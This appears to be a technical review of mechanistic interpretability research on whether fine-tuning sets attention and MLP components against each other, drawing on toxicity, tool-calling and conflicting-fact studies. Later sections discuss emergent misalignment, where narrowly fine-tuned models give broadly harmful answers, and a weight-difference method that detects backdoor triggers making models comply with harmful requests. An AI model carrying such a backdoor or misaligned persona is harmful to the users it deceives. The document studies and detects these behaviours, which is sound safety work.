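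The way a study adds up effects can also change whether attention or MLPs appear to matter more. When *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) swapped components between requests for different tools, attention heads accounted for 80% to 88% of the total effect. But the models have many more heads than MLPs, and the average MLP had 1.9 times the effect of the average head in Gemma 3 4B and 4.2 times in Qwen 3 4B. The four-condition test avoids this by comparing one whole attention block with one whole MLP.

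### The evidence from single layers

To show directly that fine-tuning makes attention and the MLP oppose each other within a layer, a study would need to take a model fine-tuned on values or social behaviour, swap each part separately in the same layer, and find opposite effects on the model's answers. No known study has done this, so the evidence for the claim is indirect.

The closest studies of values examine larger units. Raimondi and colleagues swapped the entire residual stream. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) studied how models judge the same event when its moral framing changes. The base model represented the framing, but this representation had no causal effect on its judgement. In the instruction-tuned model, the representation did affect the judgement, and the two were 8.4 times more closely aligned at the same layer. Both attention and the MLP write to that representation,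 so the alignment doesn't separate their effects.

The temporal preference study tested attention and MLP outputs separately by copying them between prompts in one model. The researchers had suspected that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the copied preference, but no single MLP had a large enough effect to explain the suppression. The largest attention and MLP effects were both positive, at +0.308 in layer 24 for attention and +0.131 in layer 27 for the MLP.

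*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of attention and the MLP opposing each other within a layer. It measured the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. At the depth where the representation is most compressed, attention increased its effective rank (roughly, the number of directions it uses) by 5.4% on average, and the MLP reduced it by 6.6%. The two changes had opposite signs in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. But effective rank describes the shape of the representation and does not show which answer it favours, and the study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning.

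*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) shows that separate and joint swaps within one layer are practical, at least in a toy transformer. After a change to the prompt made the model answer wrongly, its experiments restored the second-layer inputs to attention and to the feed-forward block, separately and together. In one training condition, restoring the feed-forward input alone recovered almost nothing, and the information reached the answer through attention's keys. The feed-forward block had little effect of its own there, rather than an effect that opposed attention's.

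## Looking for opposing parts inside a single block

The four-condition test treats each block as one unit. A block that scores near zero may have no effect on the readout, or it may contain large opposing parts that nearly cancel. Telling these cases apart requires splitting the block's output into pieces and scoring each one.

### Neurons, heads and adapter directions

For an MLP, the pieces are its neurons. A neuron with activation m and output vector v contributes m × (w · v) to a readout with direction w. Consider an invented MLP with four neurons:

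| Neuron | Activation m | Output vector along the readout, w · v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| B | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| D | −0.25 | +2.0 | −0.5 |

The positive contributions add up to +4 and the negative ones to −3.5, so the MLP contributes only +0.5 overall. Halving neuron A's activation would lower the total to −1. Neuron D's output vector points towards the behaviour, but its activation is negative, so its contribution is negative. The sign of a neuron's contribution therefore depends on both its activation and its output weights.

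An attention block splits into heads in the same way, and these can oppose each other, as the heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small do. All heads in a block read the same incoming stream, and so do all neurons in an MLP. One head's or neuron's output can't affect another's within the same block, so any interaction between their effects has to arise in later computation.

A LoRA adapter splits into as many terms as its rank. *Regularizing Subspace Redundancy of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) writes the adapter's output as:

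BAx = B₁(A₁ · x) + B₂(A₂ · x) + … + Bᵣ(Aᵣ · x)

Each term reads one number from the input x and writes one fixed direction, scaled by that number. This split is less meaningful than the split into neurons, because the same adapter has many such decompositions. Suppose a rank-2 adapter has A₁ · x = A₂ · x = 1, and B₁ and B₂ move the readout by +4 and −3.5. The following expression gives the same output for every input:

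(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ · x) + B₂((A₂ − A₁) · x)

Its two terms contribute +0.5 and 0, so the opposition has disappeared although the adapter is unchanged. Researchers often use the singular value decomposition, which picks directions at right angles and orders them by size. This makes the split reproducible, but any opposition it reveals is still between directions that this method chose.

In *ReGRA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition on rank-16 adapters. Removing the largest direction lowered scores by 8.03 percentage points on maths problems and 3.97 on two code tests. Removing some of the smaller directions slightly improved the score, and in one test the three largest directions did better than all sixteen. They also trained a second adapter, of rank 8, on top of a frozen first one. The whole second adapter raised average maths accuracy by 1.27 points, but its third direction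 alone raised it by 2.91. Five of the eight directions slightly lowered accuracy when used alone.

These results suggest that some adapter directions work against the task. But the second experiment evaluated each condition only once, so the small decreases could be noise. Each "direction" was also a set of directions, one from every adapted query, key and value matrix, so the results don't show that parts of any single block oppose each other.

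### Toxic neurons that training left in place

The most detailed work on opposing neurons concerns toxicity. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one, both relative to the base model.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. To find out how, they trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream. The classifier's weights give a toxicity direction, and the output vectors of some MLP neurons align closely with it. One such neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words.

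DPO barely changed these neurons. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Instead, many small changes in earlier MLPs shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by 10, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

They also found that the changes to the output vectors in earlier layers supported the shift in the stream on these prompts, even though most of them pointed in the opposite direction. Most of these neurons were inactive, and GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation, which reverses the direction of the change's contribution. For example, if training changes an output vector by −2 along the shift and the neuron's activation is −0.05, the change adds +0.1 along the shift.

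### Neurons that raise toxicity while the model becomes less toxic

Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity to weaker activation of the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons best aligned with the toxicity direction to their average values after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

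They then calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction fell:

drop = (m v − m′ v′) · w

Here m and v are the activation and output vector in the base model, m′ and v′ are those in the fine-tuned model, and w is the toxicity direction. The output vectors hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop came from changed activations. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more.

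Yang and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, adding up the decreases and increases separately in each layer. Both occurred within the same MLP blocks and partly cancelled, leaving a net decrease. This is evidence of opposing changes inside single MLP blocks, but it doesn't show attention opposing an MLP.

They sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to whether the output vector pointed toward toxicity (T) or away from it (A) and whether the activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N):

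| Group | Effect on toxicity before DPO | Effect after DPO | Share in Llama | Share in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Raises it | Raises it less | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| TN | Lowers it | Lowers it more | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| AP | Lowers it | Lowers it more | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| AN | Raises it | Raises it less | 25.5% | 50.9% |

The neurons that oppose the reduction are the 42% to 48% that Yang and colleagues left out of the four groups. The base model also had opposing contributions, since its TP and AN neurons pushed against its TN and AP neurons. DPO weakened the contributions of the first two groups and strengthened those of the other two.

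To test the two sides separately, Yang and colleagues set either the four groups or the opposing neurons in the base model to their average activations after DPO. The percentages apply the recovery formula to their toxicity scores:

| Model | Base | After DPO | With the four groups' new activations | With the opposing neurons' new activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 (121%) | 0.853 (−92%) |
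| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 (85%) | 0.536 (−16%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 (94%) | 0.686 (−81%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.138 (117%) | 0.611 (−33%) |

(Yang and colleagues also give 0.221 as Mistral's score after DPO, which would make its recoveries 129% and −36%.)

As expected, the supporting neurons lowered toxicity and the opposing ones raised it in all four models. But in GPT-2 medium and Llama, the second swap also damaged the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose about twentyfold in GPT-2 medium and doubled in Llama, so part of the increase in toxicity may come from the damage. Perplexity hardly changed in Gemma and Mistral, which makes their results better evidence of real opposition. The swaps covered all layers at once, so they confirm opposition among a model's MLP neurons but don't show whether it occurs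 within each block.

The swap also replaces activations that vary from token to token with a fixed average. A control that fixed the same neurons at their pre-DPO averages would show how much of the effect comes from removing this variation. The averages are taken over 20 generated tokens per prompt. If each model's activations were measured on its own continuation, part of the difference between them comes from the different text.

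The choice of readout matters here too, because a neuron that opposes the reduction on one measure of toxicity may well support it on another. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues replaced the single toxicity direction with three, which roughly corresponded to curses, mild insults and sexual terms. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons contributed less along at least one of these directions and more along at least one other. If the signs of the three changes were independent coin flips, the expected share would be 75%.

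### Heads behind emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful data about one narrow subject also behaves badly on other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

An adapter can have opposing effects on different inputs without containing opposing directions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a setup from earlier work that uses a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter writes only one direction, but the number it computes from the input can change sign, so it can push toward misalignment on some inputs and away from it on others.

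A higher-rank adapter has more directions that could oppose each other. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that as the rank rose from 1 to 64 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, broad misalignment fell close to zero while the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, became more common. The pattern did not carry over to the 14-billion-parameter model and seems specific to the larger one. Some of the added directions may counteract the broad effect. Alternatively, a larger adapter may be able to learn the narrow skill without producing the broad effect at all, which is closer to the study's interpretation. Scoring each direction separately could distinguish these two explanations.

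In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They built on *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as finding similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models.

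For each model, Haseeb and Tahir computed a misaligned direction by averaging the difference in the residual stream between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this turned the stream toward that direction at layer 23. They scored 368 heads per model and kept the top five. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models.

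Giving the five selected heads their base-model outputs reduced misaligned answers in every case:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. The selected heads clearly promote misalignment, but this method was not designed to find heads that oppose it. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads from the most positive score down and reported only those at the top, while any opposing heads would be at the bottom. They also didn't score the MLPs, which the adapters had changed too.

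In the finance model, replacing random heads raised the rate of misaligned answers by 4.6 points. This hints at opposition, because some of those heads may normally suppress misalignment. But with only nine prompts, a difference of this size could easily be noise.

The other hint comes from the three shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one, before and after replacing these heads' outputs with those of the base model. On eight of the nine prompts, the replacement lowered the preference in all three models. On the ninth it raised the preference in all three, for example from −0.05 to +0.03 in the finance model. On that prompt, the fine-tuned heads therefore favored the misaligned answer less than the base model's outputs did. The scores involve no random sampling, so the reversal is probably real, but one prompt isn't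 enough to identify its cause.

No study covered here identifies a head or an adapter direction that consistently pushes against misalignment.

### A conflict written into the training data

In the studies of toxicity and misalignment, any opposition was a by-product of training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately put a conflict into the data. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, then added a second biography for 1,000 of them that contradicted the first on the person's university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one version and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other.

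They trained GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on this mixed set, and trained a second copy of each model on a clean set without the contradictory biographies. They tested each model on the start of a biography, cut off where the two versions diverge so that either name could come next. They then projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary before and after each block to measure how the probability of each name changed.

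In every layer of GPT-2 XL, attention blocks changed the probability of both names more than MLP blocks did, with the strongest effects in layers 21 to 47. Pham and colleagues report no case of attention favouring one name while the MLPs favoured the other. Their measure could easily have missed one, because it tracks each name separately and averages over all 1,000 people. Suppose one block raises the probability of the first name by 3 points and the second by 1, while another raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. Both blocks appear to support both names, but they contribute +2 and −2 to the first name's probability minus the second's, which is the readout that matters for the conflict.

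Pham and colleagues next tested the attention blocks by copying one attention output at a time from the clean model into the mixed model on the same prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the most effective copy, at layer 44, changed the mixed model's top choice to the clean model's name in 27% of cases. Copying within the mixed model, from a prompt about another person with the same university or employer, worked in at most about 22% of cases. In Qwen3-4B, success rates reached 70%, and the most influential attention blocks were in the last four layers.

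Some swaps lowered the probability of a name when they should have raised it. For swaps between people, Pham and colleagues suggest that differences between the two biographies add noise. That can't explain why the clean model's activations often had the same effect for universities, since those swaps used the same person and prompt. Perhaps the separately trained models encode the facts differently, or other parts of the mixed model react to the copied activation. Pham and colleagues located blocks that influence which fact the model prefers, but didn't analyse why it prefers that fact.

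### Why training might leave opposing parts

Contradictory training data is the most obvious explanation. Some examples raise a readout and others lower it, and training may store the two effects in different components. The models from the biographies study are suited to testing this, because the mixed and clean versions differ only in whether they saw the contradictions. Someone still needs to measure the first name minus the second in both versions and check whether the cancellation ratio is higher in the mixed one. Researchers have located where conflicting facts influence the answer, but they haven't shown that contradictions in the data create opposing components.

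A second possibility is that training overshoots and then corrects itself elsewhere. Suppose the ideal change in a readout is +2, but an early training step raises the attention contribution by 3. The total is now too high by 1, and training lowers it through whichever weights affect it most. If the MLP supplies 0.8 of the correction and attention 0.2, attention ends at +2.8 and the MLP at −0.8. The total is now +2, so removing the opposition would not improve the fit to the training examples. If this is what happens, checkpoints saved during training should show the large contribution first and the opposing one later. None of the studies here has tested this.

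Lee et al. and Yang et al. suggest a third cause, the penalty that DPO places on moving too far from the base model. They propose that it discourages large changes in any one place, so training spreads many small changes through the network. Lee et al. contrast this with earlier work on fine-tuning without such a penalty, where the changes were concentrated in late layers. But that work used synthetic tasks, so the penalty isn't the only difference. Neither Lee et al. nor Yang et al. varied the penalty alone. Yang et al. used different penalty strengths in different models, but chose each one to preserve that model's language quality.

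Many small changes could all push the same way, so spreading out a change doesn't by itself explain opposition. A more specific explanation might be that this penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two models' output probabilities and not their weights. For example, if weight changes in two components contribute +3 and −3 on ordinary text, they cancel, so the output stays the same and the penalty is zero. If toxic prompts activate the second component less, so that its change contributes only −1, the net effect on those prompts is +2. Opposing changes would then let training alter the model's behaviour on toxic prompts without altering it on ordinary text. A penalty on the weights would tend to discourage opposing changes, because two changes of +1 are smaller than changes of +2.8 and −0.8 that produce the same total. Training the same model with each kind of penalty, at several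 strengths, would test this argument.

The toxicity results also fit a simpler explanation, in which many of the opposing changes have no function. When training alters early layers, every later neuron receives a slightly different input and its activation shifts. If those shifts were random, about half would raise toxicity and half would lower it. In fact, 52% to 58% lowered it. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (at most 0.004) between a neuron's shift in activation and how closely its output vector aligned with the toxicity direction, and they describe the shifts as largely random. If this explanation is right, a slight excess of shifts that lower toxicity would be enough, and there would be little pressure during training to remove the ones that raise it.

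## Ruling out other explanations for an apparent conflict

If random shifts can explain many of the opposing neurons in a detoxified model, they could also explain opposing blocks. A negative contribution may also date from pretraining, and the swap itself may cause a negative recovery. One or two extra measurements can usually distinguish these cases from a conflict that fine-tuning created.

### Opposition that predates fine-tuning

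The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured arises in pretraining, before any fine-tuning. It appears in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, but not in the GPT-2 and Phi models. In the families that show it, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs is typically between −0.3 and −0.15 and can reach −0.4. For comparison, when the outputs came from different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. A typical value of −0.2 is about six standard deviations below that average.

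Most of the opposition comes from the MLPs. Their outputs opposed the attention output just before them, attention outputs from earlier layers, and the previous layer's MLP output. Attention outputs opposed MLP outputs from earlier layers but agreed with one another. Patrawala and colleagues plot the comparison between attention and MLPs without giving averages, so the range of −0.3 to −0.15 describes whole layers, not the two blocks within a layer.

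The pattern persists in instruction-tuned and chat models, but there are no figures comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning makes the pattern stronger or weaker.

Opposition that existed before fine-tuning can also grow without any change to the weights that produce it. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer's output changes after a small push to its input. A response of −1 cancels the push, 0 leaves it unchanged, and a positive response adds to it. They looked at the fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the later layer removed some of what it received and reinforced some of the rest. Where they didn't, the responses clustered around 0.

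Suppose an attention block contributes +1 to a readout, and a later MLP responds with −0.6 for every unit it receives. If fine-tuning raises the attention contribution to +4 without changing the MLP's weights, the MLP's contribution goes from −0.6 to −2.4. The opposition has quadrupled, but the cancellation ratio is still 0.6. A larger negative contribution from the MLP after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a new conflict. The test with a frozen MLP output can distinguish this kind of reaction from a change in the MLP's weights.

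The amount of opposition depends on the token too. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many of the 31 neighbouring pairs of layers had a cosine below −0.1:

| Token | Opposing pairs, on average |
|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0 |
| "sustainability" | 7.6 |
| "assistant" | 12.2 |
| Line break | 12.4 |
| "202" (part of a longer number) | 16.7 |

The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Researchers often take measurements just before a chat model's answer, at markers such as the word "assistant" or a line break. If only the fine-tuned model receives the chat format, it may show more opposition simply because the measurement falls on a different kind of token.

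The basic check is to repeat every measurement on the base model, with the same tokens and at the same positions. A second check is to fine-tune the same base model on unrelated data, such as cooking questions, with the same method and number of steps. Suppose attention contributes −1.0 to refusal in the base model and −2.5 after refusal training. If it contributes −2.3 after training on cooking questions, fine-tuning in general accounts for −1.3 of the −1.5 change, and only −0.2 can be attributed to refusal training.

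### A last MLP that lowers the leading answer

Some components oppose whichever answer is ahead. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gives a clear example, in which models had to choose a tool, such as a weather service or a web search, to handle a user's request. For two requests that needed different tools, the experiment copied the last layer's MLP output at the final prompt token from one run into the other.

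The copy moved the recipient further from the donor's tool, whereas it should have moved it closer if that MLP helped to choose the tool. Average recovery over 16 pairs of prompts was −24% in both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

The reason is that the last MLP lowers the score of the tool that the model is about to name. In ordinary runs without any copying, its output narrowed the gap between the two tools in 27 of 32 cases in Gemma and 30 of 32 in Qwen. An invented example shows how this leads to negative recovery. The readout is the "weather" logit minus the "search" logit:

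| Run | Before the last MLP | Last MLP | Final readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather request | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| Search request | −6 | +1 | −5 |
| Weather request with the search run's MLP output | +6 | +1 | +7 |

The copy moves the readout from +5 to +7, away from the donor's value of −5. Recovery is therefore (7 − 5) ÷ (−5 − 5), or −20%. The MLP works the same way in both runs, and neither run contains a component that inherently favours the wrong tool.

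Normalisation doesn't seem to explain the apparent conflict. The change in the MLP's output, measured along the difference between the two tools' output vectors, had the same sign as the actual effect in all 16 pairs for each model. Its median size was 98% of the actual effect in Gemma and 100% in Qwen.

The same could happen in a swap between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose the base model complies with a harmful request, the fine-tuned model refuses it, and the last MLP in each lowers the leading answer. Copying the fine-tuned MLP's output into the base model would lower "refuse", so recovery would be negative. It would look as if fine-tuning had made the last layer oppose refusal.

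Testing on harmless requests would show whether the MLP opposes refusal specifically or whichever answer is leading. When the model is about to comply, an MLP that opposes refusal should still lower the score for "refuse", while one that opposes the leading answer should lower the score for "comply". Swapping the MLP's weights between the base and fine-tuned models would also help. If fine-tuning left the tendency to oppose the leading answer unchanged, the swap should have little effect on it.

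This may also explain why the layer 35 MLP's effect on "short" reversed when the correct answer changed in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Layer 35 is the last layer of that model, which is the same size as Qwen 3 4B and from the same family. The researchers suggest a computation specific to "short", but they don't rule out an effect of the output matrix. An MLP that lowers the leading answer would produce the same reversal, and the tool-calling result makes that explanation more plausible.

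### Later components that compensate

When a researcher removes a component, later components often partly compensate for it. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Researchers suspect that one contributor is copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from the text.

Self-repair can make a component look weaker than it is, or even reverse its sign. Suppose attention contributes +3 and the MLP +1, for a total of +4. After the researcher deletes the attention output, two reactions are possible:

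| | Attention | MLP | Total | Effect credited to attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +3 | +1 | +4 | |
| Attention deleted, MLP partly compensates | 0 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Attention deleted, MLP overcompensates | 0 | +5 | +5 | −1 |

In the last row, deleting attention raises the readout, so attention seems to oppose a behaviour that it directly supports.

Copy suppression can produce a real opposing effect that fine-tuning didn't train. Suppose one head raises the score of a repeated word by 4 and a suppressing head lowers it by 2. If fine-tuning makes the first head raise the score by 8, the second may lower it by 4, even though its weights haven't changed. The two heads do have opposite effects, but the suppressing head would respond the same way to any other repeated word that became the top prediction.

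Holding later components at their original outputs removes these reactions from the measurement. It also helps to avoid deletion, because an output of zero may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. The other model's output is usually a less drastic replacement, and a researcher can introduce it gradually:

patched output = a + t(a′ − a), with t rising from 0 to 1

Here a is the base output and a′ is the fine-tuned output. The sign is more trustworthy if the readout moves steadily in one direction as t rises than if the readout reverses near the end.

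When Patrawala and colleagues gradually scaled a layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly up to twice the output's normal size, but began to weaken at much larger multiples. They warn that extreme scaling creates states that don't occur in normal use, and that the compensation they saw after removing a layer's output may be separate from the correction they saw in ordinary runs.

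### A direction that opens an unused pathway

A search inside a block can also find a direction along which a swap changes the model's answer, even when the block plays no part in producing that answer, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Their explanation involves two kinds of direction. A disconnected direction has different values in the two runs but cannot affect anything later in the model. A dormant direction could change the answer but has nearly the same value in both runs. Swapping along a mixture of the two can transfer the difference from the disconnected direction to the dormant one.

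In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, and the later layers read only the second. The activation is (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B. The second coordinate is 0 in both, so the block contributes nothing to the difference between the runs.

Now choose the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which is halfway between the two coordinates. The swap sets the amount of v in run B to its value in run A:

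patched B = B + (v · A − v · B) v = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The later layers now read 1, a value that occurs in neither run. Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0), which they read as 0. Replacing either coordinate alone would also have left their reading at 0.

Researchers looking for conflict have even more reason to be careful, because the sign of this effect is arbitrary. If v is (1, −1)/√2, the same swap gives (0, −1), and the later layers read −1. The same idle block can therefore appear to support a behaviour or oppose it, depending on which direction the researcher picks.

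Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They paired sentences that differed only in which name came first, and tried to make the model give the wrong name by swapping activations in layer 8. They used an optimisation method to find the single direction with the strongest effect. The figures show how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead, where 100% removes the lead entirely:

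| What they swapped | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The best direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they cannot read | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "can read" refers to the queries of three later heads that select the name, which is an approximation.)

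In the MLP column, one direction reduces the lead by 46.7%, but most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that nothing later can read is removed. The whole block slightly increases the lead, so this result could easily be mistaken for a hidden conflict in which the rest of the block is counteracting the direction. In the residual stream, the best direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

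MLPs are especially prone to this illusion because they usually have about four times as many neurons as the stream they write to has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neuron activations produce an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations cannot affect the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect than in the original MLP.

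They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts. They also proved that for each of these one-direction swaps, there is a rank-1 change to the MLP's output matrix that produces the same output at the swapped token. Finding a small weight edit that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the answer there.

The checks are to swap the whole activation as well, remove the part that doesn't affect later components, and repeat the search in the residual stream. The residual stream is safer because every later component depends on it, so no earlier signal can bypass the swap. This problem affects searches for opposing directions among a block's neurons, but not swaps of a block's whole output, as in the four-condition test.

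### Hybrid states and shifted coordinates

A whole-output swap still relies on both models encoding information the same way, and a mismatch can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose the later layers read refusal along (1, 0) in the base model and along (0.6, 0.8) in the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned MLP writes (−1, 3). This vector contributes −0.6 + 2.4 = +1.8 to refusal in the fine-tuned model, but −1 when copied into the base model. Recovery may therefore be negative even though the MLP supports refusal in the fine-tuned model.

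One way to check for such a shift is to build a simple classifier from one model's activations and apply it to the other's. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* did this by averaging the residual stream for each tool and assigning each new request to the tool with the most similar average. In the middle layers, averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when applied to its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, so fine-tuning had left these directions recognisable.

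This is reassuring, but the comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores length and so would miss a change in scale. Later layers might also respond differently to the same direction. Swapping components both ways between the base and fine-tuned models is a more direct test. In the example, putting the base MLP back into the fine-tuned model would probably lower refusal, which would contradict the apparent opposition in the base model.

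Random changes of the same size show how much a copied activation might disturb the model regardless of its content. The tool-calling experiments tested random directions in the residual stream, scaled to match the part of the activation difference under study. Across five models and all tested layers, average recovery from these random directions ranged from −5.3% to +8.8%. A recovery of −5% would therefore mean little in that setting. The last MLP's −24% is well outside this range, although the random directions were scaled to match a different swap.

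Recoveries that add up to far more than 100% can also suggest a conflict that isn't there. In the first layer of Qwen 3 4B, copying the attention outputs at all the request's tokens recovered 99% of the gap, and copying the MLP outputs at the same tokens also recovered 99%. If the model were purely additive, a total of 198% would mean that other components strongly opposed these two. But either copy nearly replaced one request with the other, so the two recoveries measured the same effect.

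### A conflict that component swaps refuted

In the temporal preference study, a reasonable suspicion turned out to be wrong. One of its experiments asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to classify time horizons as short or long. The researchers took 160 pairs of prompts with different answers and copied activations from the run on one prompt into the run on the other.

The researchers first copied the whole residual stream at the final token. Copying it before layer 20 had no clear effect, and layers 20 to 27 accounted for about 80% of the final effect on the difference between the two answers' logits. But the probability of the wrong answer kept falling in later layers. When the correct answer was "long", suppression of "short" didn't reach 90% of its final size until layer 35. They therefore suspected that late MLPs suppressed the wrong answer while attention promoted the correct one.

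They then copied the MLP outputs one layer at a time. If a late MLP were suppressing the wrong answer, its output should have clearly lowered that answer's log-probability. The largest drop was only 0.121, from layer 27 when "short" was correct. When "long" was correct, the MLPs in layers 27 and 28 slightly raised the wrong answer's log-probability, by 0.078 and 0.045.

The strongest MLP effect on the difference between the answers was less than half the size of the strongest attention effect, and most of the MLPs that mattered pushed in the same direction as attention. The late suppression came from many small contributions by both attention and MLP blocks, which the curve for the whole stream couldn't have shown.

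The last MLP remained an exception, with effects that opposed the correct answer. When the researchers copied outputs at all token positions instead of only the final one, MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and layer 18 had some of the largest MLP effects, which the earlier measurement had missed. The result therefore refutes a division of labour at the final token, in one model and on one task. All the swaps were between prompts, so they don't test what fine-tuning changed.

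### A checklist of controls

Before concluding that fine-tuning set attention against an MLP, a researcher should have results from five controls:

1. **Base model.** Repeat every measurement on the same tokens and at the same positions. If the opposition is equally strong there, the fine-tuned model inherited it.
2. **Unrelated fine-tune.** Train the same base model with the same method on data that doesn't involve the behaviour. If the opposition grows by the same amount, the behaviour isn't the reason.
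3. **Several training seeds.** Repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds and report the sign in each run. One run can mislead, as in Zhou's experiments with invented codes, where even the sign of the interaction varied between Llama runs.
4. **Matched random components.** Swap other components of the same type, in the same number and at similar depths, or random directions of the same length. The suspected conflict should exceed the range that these produce.
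5. **Intervals over prompts.** Resample whole prompts, and keep related ones together. In the tool-calling study, Gemma 3 4B switched to the intended tool in 56% of 210 pairs, with an interval of about ±7 percentage points if every pair counts as independent. But each target tool appeared in 14 pairs, and resampling by target tool widened the interval to about ±20 points.

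## Reading a model's values from its weights when components disagree

The controls above help a researcher who already suspects a particular conflict. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often has no such suspicion and may never have seen the training data. If the base model is available, the auditor can subtract its weights and look for structure in the difference, ΔW. Researchers have used this approach to recover secret triggers, training topics and supposedly erased knowledge. Whether the approach can also reveal a model's values depends partly on how it handles opposing changes.

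### Singular vectors of the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, applied the singular value decomposition to two matrices in every layer: the one that writes attention's output to the residual stream, and the MLP's down-projection, which does the same for the MLP. In symbols:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ is a term's size, v · input is the number it computes from the input, and u is the direction it adds to the output. Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 largest terms of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer. As the model processes text, their method measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and every u, and flags any value outside the range seen so far.

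They tested the method on backdoors, hidden phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers that followed the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were also common in the ordinary conversations used to set the range. False alarms stayed below 1%. In three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, it flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of answers about that topic.

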